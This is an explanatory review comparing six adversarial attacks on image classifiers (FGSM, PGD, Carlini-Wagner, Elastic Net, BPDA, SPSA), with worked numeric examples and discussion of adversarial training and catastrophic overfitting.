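# Six adversarial attacks on neural networks compared: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Elastic Net, BPDA and SPSA

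## What does an adversarial attack look for, and how do the six methods differ?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, usually neural networks, which take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. A network that labelled a picture "bagel" may label it "piano" after a change too small for a person to notice. The difference between the changed input and the original is called the perturbation, and an adversarial attack is a procedure for computing one.

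Some researchers study attacks because real adversaries could use them, for instance to sneak malware past a detector. Others use attacks to measure robustness, since an attack can expose failures that ordinary testing would almost never find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure, while a directed search may find one quickly.

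Accounts of adversarial attacks usually start with two papers from 2013, which *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) credits with the discovery. One is *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (posted online in 2017). They attacked detectors that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing one may corrupt the file, but five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector, which adds up weighted counts and compares the sum with a threshold.

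The other is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed the effect in deep image networks. In one test on a small network for handwritten digits, computed perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (where the range from black to white is 1) made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, so an attack searches for a good direction.

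Many attacks have followed. Six that recur in the literature are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Elastic Net attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA).

### How large is a perturbation?

"Slightly" needs a number, and researchers mostly use one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. Take an input of three values and a perturbation of (0.2, 0, -0.1). Its L1 norm is 0.3, its L2 norm is about 0.224 and its L-infinity norm is 0.2. (Some work also counts how many values changed at all, under the name L0.)

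The norm determines which changes count as small. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the customary limits for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs with 3,072 values each: 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit, but the change has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An attacker can also change a dozen values from 0 to 1 and stay within the L1 limit, although that is the largest L-infinity change possible. A model that holds up under one norm may therefore be weak under another.

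Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms measures human perception well. For malware, the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms as precise enough to test claims against, and argue that a model that fails under small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Passing such a test does not assure that a model will withstand realistic changes.

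### The margin and its gradient

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The prediction is wrong when the margin is negative, so an attacker tries to push it below zero.

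A classifier with three inputs and two classes is enough to show how all six attacks work. Each input must lie between 0 and 1, and for an input of the true class the margin is

m(x) = 4x1 - 2x2 + x3 - 0.8

At the starting point x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), this gives 2 - 1 + 0.5 - 0.8 = 0.7, so the classifier is right by a moderate margin.

The gradient with respect to the input lists how fast the margin changes as each input value changes. Here it is (4, -2, 1), so raising x1 by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.04, and raising x2 by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02. The software that trains a neural network also computes this gradient. An attack adjusts the input while holding the weights fixed, which is the reverse of training.

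The gradient is the same everywhere in a linear classifier but varies from point to point in a neural network, where it is reliable only near the point at which it was computed. Still, the linear example is closer to a real network than it may seem. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because of their linear nature. Carlini and Wagner later found, on two small-image datasets, that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the straight path from an image to its adversarial example.

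Some attacks maximise a loss instead of minimising the margin. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. At the starting point of the example, that probability is about 0.67 and the loss is about 0.40. With two classes, the loss rises exactly when the margin falls. With three or more, the loss and the margin can rank points differently. Suppose a model gives the true class 0.40 and two others 0.30 each. It classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 0.92. If it instead gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, it misclassifies the input, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who only maximises cross-entropy can therefore choose a point that the model classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies.

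All six attacks are designed for inputs whose values can change by any small amount. Pixels come close to this. Carlini and Wagner treat pixel intensities as continuous, solve the problem, and then round each pixel to one of its 256 permitted levels. Rounding slightly weakens their attack because its perturbations are so small, so where necessary they correct for it by adjusting one pixel at a time. Rounding doesn't solve the problem for text, because no word is 0.01 away from another. Biggio and colleagues had already faced this difficulty with keyword counts, which must be whole numbers, so a plain gradient step gives counts that no file can have. They instead chose, among the possible neighbouring files, the one whose change lines up best with the gradient. Attacks on text need some similar addition, so the six methods do not apply to it directly.

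### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a particular wrong class chosen by the attacker. That class's logit must therefore exceed all the others. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, calls these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific", respectively. With only two classes, as in the example above, the two goals are the same.

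An attacker can also use targeted runs to reach an untargeted goal, by aiming at each wrong class in turn and keeping the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner regard an ordinary untargeted attack as a version of this procedure that requires less computation but is often less accurate. Scionis and colleagues similarly aim runs at the nine most likely wrong classes and accept any misclassification that results. Because hitting a chosen class is harder than causing any misclassification, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which goal it refers to.

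Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradient, while a black-box attacker can only observe outputs. Li and colleagues divide the black-box case by whether the attacker sees the scores for each class or just the final label. Researchers testing a defence normally assume a white-box attacker, even if a real adversary would know less. Carlini and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

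### Two problems, one curve

Write x for the original input, y for its true label, δ for the perturbation and ‖δ‖ for its size in the chosen norm. A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit, epsilon (ε), and searches within it for the most damaging perturbation:

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

A minimum-norm attack has no preset limit and searches for the smallest perturbation that works:

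minimise ‖δ‖, subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

Both problems date from the beginning of the field. Biggio and colleagues posed the fixed-budget problem, using the classifier's score instead of the loss. They thought it pointless to stop just across the decision boundary, because a defender could undo the attack by moving the threshold slightly. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem, using the L2 norm and a target class. They could not solve it exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss, and searched for a weight that gave a small perturbation that produced the target class.

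Both problems can be described using d*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on input x. Some perturbation of size at most ε fools the model exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε. Robust accuracy at ε, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore the share of inputs with d*(x) > ε.

Suppose that five images have smallest perturbations of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, where 0 means that the model was already wrong. Robust accuracy is 80% at an epsilon of 0, where it equals ordinary accuracy. It falls to 40% at 0.03 and reaches zero at 0.09. Plotting robust accuracy against epsilon gives a descending curve. A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve from one run per image, while a fixed-budget attack produces one point and must be rerun for each further epsilon. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*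 (2021) stresses this advantage of minimum-norm attacks.

The curve matters because two models' curves can cross. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which tested 16 defences with 15 attacks, warned that accuracy at a few chosen epsilons may not reflect a model's overall behaviour. When Scionis and colleagues later moved epsilon away from the usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, all ten models shifted by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

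That is a good reason to distrust rankings made at a single epsilon, but fixed-budget attacks are still useful. A defence may claim robustness only up to a stated limit, such as an L2 norm of 1.5, and Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack must stay within that limit to count as breaking the defence. A single point on the curve is enough to test such a claim.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

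Neither problem has an exact solution that anyone can compute for a typical large network, and so every attack is a search that may stop short. This makes its results lopsided. If an attack returns a perturbation of size 0.05 that fools the model, one run of the model confirms it, and d*(x) is certainly no more than 0.05. If the attack returns nothing, there may be no such perturbation, or the search may have missed it. Robust accuracy as measured by any attack is therefore an upper bound: the true figure can be lower, never higher. (Papers that measure loss in place of accuracy speak of a lower bound, which is the same fact with the sign reversed.)

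In early experiments on PDF files by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. They traced this to flat regions of the networks' output, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stops after a few steps. When they added a term that drew each malicious file towards known harmless ones, the search continued and many more files evaded detection by the same networks. Later work calls this problem gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them.

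Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found the same thing in published defences. One ImageNet defence, which placed a denoiser in front of the classifier, had 75% accuracy under the attack its designers used but 0% under a stronger attack at the same epsilon. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true risk and the risk that the attack reveals. The true risk is unknown, so the obscurity is too, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it.

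Running several attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy if their results are combined input by input. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images, and 10 of those images are the same. Each attack alone suggests a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they show that it is at most 30%. Scionis and colleagues build their "attack frontier" this way, keeping the smallest perturbation that any attack in a pool has found for each image. The frontier is still only an upper bound, and it depends on which attacks are in the pool.

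A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within epsilon works. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly ones designed with them in mind. Carlini and colleagues point out that the proofs cover only the inputs examined.

### Six names for different kinds of thing

An adversarial attack consists of at least four separate choices, and the names of the six attacks do not all refer to the same ones. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a defence, lists the six one after another, as many papers do, which makes them look like alternative ways to do the same job.

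| Attack | Limit on distortion | Loss | Source of the gradient | Movement of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed epsilon, L-infinity | Cross-entropy | The model | One step that changes each value by epsilon |
| PGD | Fixed epsilon, usually L-infinity | Cross-entropy; margin in some versions | The model | Many small steps, each followed by a return to the permitted region |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2 version) | None; squared L2 norm added as a cost | Margin | The model | Many descent steps, repeated with different weights on cost and loss |
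| Elastic Net | None; squared L2 norm and a multiple of the L1 norm added as costs | Margin | The model | Many descent steps, again with a weight to tune |
| BPDA | That of the attack it serves | That of the attack it serves | The model with a differentiable stand-in for a layer that blocks the gradient | That of the attack it serves |
| SPSA | Fixed epsilon, L-infinity | Margin | An estimate from outputs at random nearby points | Many small steps, each followed by a return to the permitted region |

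FGSM and PGD address the fixed-budget problem. Carlini-Wagner and Elastic Net address the minimum-norm problem, in the weighted form that Szegedy and colleagues used. BPDA only supplies a gradient where a defence has removed the usual one, and another attack must use that gradient to address either problem. Shan and colleagues pair it with PGD. SPSA, as Uesato and colleagues apply it, is a complete fixed-budget attack, though only its gradient estimate is new. Papers often call SPSA "gradient-free", meaning that the attacker never computes the model's exact gradient.

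Changing a single choice turns some of these attacks into others. PGD with one step of size epsilon, starting from the original input, is FGSM. The Elastic Net objective becomes the Carlini-Wagner objective when the weight on the L1 term is zero. BPDA changes nothing on a model that has no blocked layer, and SPSA with an exact gradient instead of an estimate would be a form of PGD that follows the margin. A report that a model withstood "BPDA" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the loss, the epsilon and the attack that used the gradient.

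The sign in the attack formulas also differs between papers. An untargeted attacker moves up the gradient of the true class's loss, and a targeted attacker moves down the gradient of the target class's loss. Carlini and Wagner therefore print FGSM with a minus sign and a target label. Shan and colleagues print FGSM and PGD with a plus sign and a target label, which, taken literally, would move the input away from the target.

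## What can a single gradient step find, and what does it miss?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves the input once. It treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate across the whole permitted region. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original input. On that assumption, a perturbation δ raises the loss by

g1δ1 + g2δ2 + ... + gnδn

An L-infinity limit lets each change take any value from -ε to +ε, whatever the other changes are, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The most that input i can contribute is ε|gi|, and the attacker gets it by changing that input by the full ε in the direction of gi's sign. An input with a tiny effect moves as far as one with a large effect, because moving it uses up nobody else's allowance. (Under an L2 limit the changes do share an allowance, and the best step is proportional to the gradient itself.)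 The untargeted attack is therefore

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of loss(x, y))

where y is the true label. For a chosen wrong class t, the targeted attack is

x' = x - ε · sign(gradient of loss(x, t))

The plus sign makes the true class less probable, and the minus sign makes the target class more probable. In both cases, the attacker then clips all values to the range from 0 to 1.

In the three-input classifier, the margin's gradient is (4, -2, 1). The loss rises as the margin falls, so its gradient has the opposite signs, at about (-1.33, 0.66, -0.33), and the step is ε times (-1, +1, -1). This lowers the margin by (4 + 2 + 1)ε = 7ε. The margin starts at 0.7, so it reaches zero at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.11, the input becomes (0.39, 0.61, 0.39), the margin is -0.07 and the classifier is wrong.

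No smaller L-infinity perturbation could have done this, since every input already contributes as much as it can. FGSM is exact here because the gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, another two-class linear model. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With three or more classes, FGSM is not guaranteed to be exact even for a linear model, because the cross-entropy gradient mixes the weights of several classes in proportions that change as the input changes.

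The same arithmetic shows why imperceptible changes can be enough. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of w, FGSM shifts the output by εwn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, changing every input by 8/255 in the right direction shifts the output by about 0.96. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller.

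### Are networks vulnerable because they are linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from a hypothesis about why adversarial examples exist. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They argued the reverse: designers favour components that behave almost linearly, since these are easier to train, and an almost linear model with many inputs is open to exactly this kind of accumulation. An attack that treats a network as linear should then work well. Their tests on undefended models of 2014 gave these results:

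| Model | Data | Epsilon | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. A maxout network consists of piecewise linear units, whereas an RBF network is strongly nonlinear because its units respond only to inputs close to a learned point. The RBF network still made many errors, but with almost no confidence in them.

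These epsilons are not small by later standards. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 epsilon applies to rescaled pixels, so it isn't comparable with the 8/255 that later became customary.

The hypothesis may also explain why one model's adversarial examples often fool another. If different networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make similar mistakes. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF and maxout networks were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

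The main objection is that linearity is not enough to explain adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the class boundary must also lie close to the data and tilt relative to it. Suppose that two classes differ only in x1, and that x2 is 0.5 in every image. The scores x1 - 0.5 and (x1 - 0.5) + 10(x2 - 0.5) classify all these images identically. At the point (0.8, 0.5), an attacker has to change x1 by 0.3 to bring the first score to zero, but can do the same to the second by changing each input by about 0.027. Both classifiers are linear, but only the second is fragile. Dimension and linearity explain how small changes can add up, but something else has to explain why training gives weight to directions in which the data hardly vary.

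Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linearity hypothesis in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they apply different linear functions in different regions of the input space. If the hypothesis were literally true, an image and its FGSM example would lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur found them in different regions, with more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and concluded that this falsifies the hypothesis's basic assumption. Their result rules out the literal version, but not the weaker claim that the gradient at an image often points in a direction that causes an error, because a path can cross many regions and still lead to one. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists further experiments in favour of linearity but reports no universally accepted explanation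 for adversarial examples.

### How curvature defeats one step

The approximation behind FGSM ignores curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. The resulting error grows roughly with the square of the step, so doubling epsilon doubles the predicted gain and about quadruples the error. Suppose that the margin at distance s along the FGSM direction is

m(s) = 0.04 - 2s + 20s²

The slope at the start is -2, which predicts a margin of -0.16 after a step of 0.1. The true margin there is 0.04, the same as at the start. A step of 0.05 would have reached -0.01 and fooled the model, but FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 always takes the full step. FGSM can therefore do worse with a larger epsilon. An exact attack never would, because every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1. Curvature can also make the direction wrong, because FGSM chooses the sign of each change from the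 gradient at the starting point, and a value that should rise at first may need to fall later.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure how far a model departs from the ideal case using "gradient alignment", the average cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point within epsilon of it. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction. A value near 0 means that the two gradients are almost perpendicular, so the starting gradient is a poor guide to the rest of the region.

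### Training on one-step examples

Because FGSM takes little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could use it for adversarial training, generating new examples against the model as its weights changed. The error rate of a maxout network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of similar size made little difference, with two versions giving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. But they measured the improvement with FGSM, the same attack they used in training.

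Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that such training can succeed on its own terms in two ways. The model may become robust, or its loss may become so curved near the training images that one gradient step finds only weak perturbations. They called the second outcome a "degenerate" minimum, and showed it in an ImageNet network, Inception v3, that Kurakin and others had trained on one-step examples in earlier work. The attack was the targeted form of FGSM, aimed at the class the model considered least likely. With an epsilon of 16/256, the error rates were:

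| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the model's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The second network is almost as accurate against the attack used in training as it is on clean images. But perturbations computed on a different network cause more errors than those computed with the network's own weights, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Using half of epsilon for a random step and the other half for a gradient step more than doubles the error rate. On this network, that attack also causes more errors than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction.

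The masking here differs from the flat regions that stopped the early PDF attacks. The trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed in a less useful direction: the cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Training had weakened the attack itself, since Tramèr and colleagues found that one-step perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against the ordinary Inception v3 than those computed on Inception v4.

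### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training does not always end this way. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at an epsilon of 8/255 and tested them with PGD, which takes many small steps. Plain FGSM training gave 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting the FGSM step from a random point in the permitted region raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%. A slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to zero. Training on seven-step PGD examples reached 50.69%, but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM training.

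The failed runs were robust for a while, then abruptly lost their robustness, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In one such run, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the collapse at around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. A sudden rise in FGSM accuracy during training is a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting.

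Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helped because it exposed the model to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to perturbations that change every value by exactly epsilon, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety of that kind was unnecessary. They argue instead that a random start followed by clipping makes the average perturbation shorter in L2, and the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as the random start (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). The random start also only delayed the failure until perturbations were larger, and robust accuracy was zero again at an epsilon of 10/255.

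They found the strongest evidence that local nonlinearity causes the collapse in a network with one layer and four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such a filter in deep networks, but penalizing misaligned gradients during training prevented the collapse there too. The penalty made training take about three times as long.

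Later work describes the nonlinearity more precisely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few one-step "adversarial" examples already lower the loss before the collapse. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network at a fixed epsilon and then varied the length of the FGSM step. After the collapse, accuracy was high against steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. As in the quadratic example above, a short step succeeds and a long one overshoots. They call this problem "epsilon overfitting", meaning that the network lowers its loss where the fixed-length training step lands but leaves errors between the original input and that point. They report that varying the step length during training consistently prevented the collapse.

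Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives the most direct answer so far to why training doesn't repair the damage. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Finer checkpoints showed that the collapse took about 75 batches. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that a robust solution and a degenerate one could both satisfy one-step training. Pan's measurements show that the training loss is nearly constant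 along a path between two such solutions, so minimizing it does little to move the weights back toward the robust one.

This explains why the collapse persists better than why it begins. Pan's mathematical argument assumes that the weights drift without bias, which Pan concedes is not true of plain FGSM training. The work is also a single-author preprint. Another preprint, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the image's content. That would fit the cases where FGSM accuracy exceeds clean accuracy, because the perturbation would then help the network find the right label. The accounts are compatible, but none explains what starts the collapse in a particular run.

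When it works, one-step training now produces networks nearly as robust as those from PGD training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods on the same CIFAR-10 network, using a strong set of attacks, AutoAttack. The best one-step method they list reached 50.10% robust accuracy after 49 minutes of training, against 50.49% after 117 minutes for PGD training with averaged weights. Plain FGSM training reached 37.28%, but they kept the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so that score does not reflect any later collapse.

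Recent methods can still fail this way. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training with a noisy start and an added consistency penalty collapsed in one of three runs. Ten-step PGD may also miss such a failure. In Pan and Yao's comparison, ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity, averaged 50.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs.

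## How does PGD search within a fixed limit, and when does it get stuck?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's one long step with many short ones and computes a new gradient before each. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within epsilon of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and take a small step that should raise the loss.
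3. If the step has left the permitted region, move to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times or, as Li and colleagues note, until the model misclassifies the input.
5. If there is compute to spare, restart from another random point. The attack succeeds if any run fools the model.

(The attacker climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word. "Descent" refers to the same movement on the negative of the loss.)

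Under an L-infinity limit, with a step size of α, the update is

x(t+1) = P( x(t) + α · sign(gradient of loss(x(t), y)) )

where P clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Under an L2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient g by its length instead of taking signs:

x(t+1) = P( x(t) + α · g / ‖g‖ )

Here P shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε without changing its direction, and then clips to the range from 0 to 1. For example, a perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has an L2 norm of 0.5. An L2 limit of 0.25 shrinks it to (0.15, 0.2), while an L-infinity limit of 0.35 cuts only the second value, giving (0.3, 0.35). Both updates discard the length of the gradient, so α alone determines how far each step goes.

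On the three-input classifier, PGD gains nothing over FGSM. With an epsilon of 0.11, a step of 0.04 and a start at the original input, each value has changed by 0.04 after one step and 0.08 after two. The third step would bring the change to 0.12, but the projection cuts it to 0.11. The result is (0.39, 0.61, 0.39), the same point that FGSM reached in one step. An L2 step of 0.04 from the same start changes the inputs by about (-0.035, 0.017, -0.009). x1 changes most because it has the largest effect on the margin.

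The basic iterative method, from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), was a close predecessor of PGD. It started at the original image, and each step changed every pixel by one of its 256 levels and then clipped the result. With ε also counted in levels, the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so an ε of 8 meant ten steps. PGD adds the random start and usually runs for more steps.

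Kurakin and colleagues compared their iterative attack with FGSM on 50,000 ImageNet images. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at an epsilon of 2, but raising epsilon as far as 32 barely lowered it further. The iterative attack caused more errors than FGSM at every epsilon below 48, and its perturbations did less damage to the image.

### An example with a curved margin

A small example shows what the extra steps can do. Suppose that an attacker can change two inputs by d1 and d2, neither by more than 0.1, and that the margin is

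m = 0.5 - 100 · d1 · d2

The margin's gradient is (-100d2, -100d1), which is zero at the original input. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM does not move at all. Yet the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) gives a margin of -0.5. PGD's random start moves the attacker off the flat point, and what happens next depends on where the run starts and on the step size:

| Start | Step | Perturbations | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|
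| (0.02, 0.01) | 0.04 | (0.02, 0.01), (0.06, 0.05), (0.10, 0.09) | 0.48, 0.20, -0.40 |
| (0.02, -0.01) | 0.04 | (0.02, -0.01), (-0.02, 0.03), (0.02, -0.01), and so on forever | 0.52, 0.56, 0.52, ... |
| (0.02, -0.01) | 0.02 | (0.02, -0.01), (0, 0.01), (0.02, 0.01), (0.04, 0.03), (0.06, 0.05), (0.08, 0.07) | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48, 0.38, 0.20, -0.06 |

In the second row, the gradient correctly shows that d1 should fall and d2 should rise. But both values overshoot zero, so both signs flip and the next step undoes the last one. Taking more steps would not help. Halving the step size breaks the symmetry, because d1 then lands exactly on zero while d2 passes it.

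Restarts also help. With a step of 0.04, a uniformly random start leads into such a cycle 18% of the time, so two independent starts both fail about 3% of the time, and five all fail about 0.02%. Restarts help less if most of the permitted region leads into a trap.

### Training against PGD

PGD owes its standing largely to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who treated attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

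minimise over the weights: the average over images of [ the maximum over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training. If the cross-entropy loss stays below about 0.69 throughout the permitted region, the true class always has more than half of the probability, so no permitted perturbation can fool the model. PGD cannot confirm that the loss stays below this level because, like any attack, it may miss the true maximum.

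Mądry and colleagues train a network by running PGD on each image, then updating the weights on the perturbed image while holding the perturbation fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and there is a single worst perturbation. They acknowledge that their networks do not meet these conditions exactly, but the loss on the perturbed images fell steadily during training.

For MNIST they used an epsilon of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they used an epsilon of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Each run began at a random point, but they saw no need for restarts in training, since every image gets a new start the next time it comes up. The trained networks had these accuracies:

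| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | |
| PGD on the margin, 40 steps (MNIST) or 30 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 46.8% |

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of the same design had only 3.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and one trained on FGSM examples had 0.0%. The robust network was less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, which classified 95.2% of them correctly.

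It also took a large network. The CIFAR-10 network in the table has layers ten times as wide as the standard version. The standard version reached 43.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and only 79.4% on clean images. On MNIST, the smallest networks returned the same class for every image after PGD training, although ordinary training gave them good accuracy. According to Mądry and colleagues, this happens because separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

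The robustness was specific to the training epsilon. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after epsilon passed 0.3. Some drop is unavoidable at large epsilons, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

### Is PGD close to the best gradient attack?

Mądry and colleagues claimed that an attacker who uses only the gradient of the loss will not find much better perturbations than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means using gradients but not curvature. If this is right, a network trained to resist PGD should resist every first-order attack.

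Mądry and colleagues based the claim mainly on restarts. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points each until the loss levelled off. The final losses for an image lay close together, with no extreme outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, so the runs had not all converged on one place. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM perturbations never do. Since many separate searches had reached similar losses, they inferred that points with a much higher loss must be rare or hard to find with gradients, but acknowledged that isolated ones might still exist.

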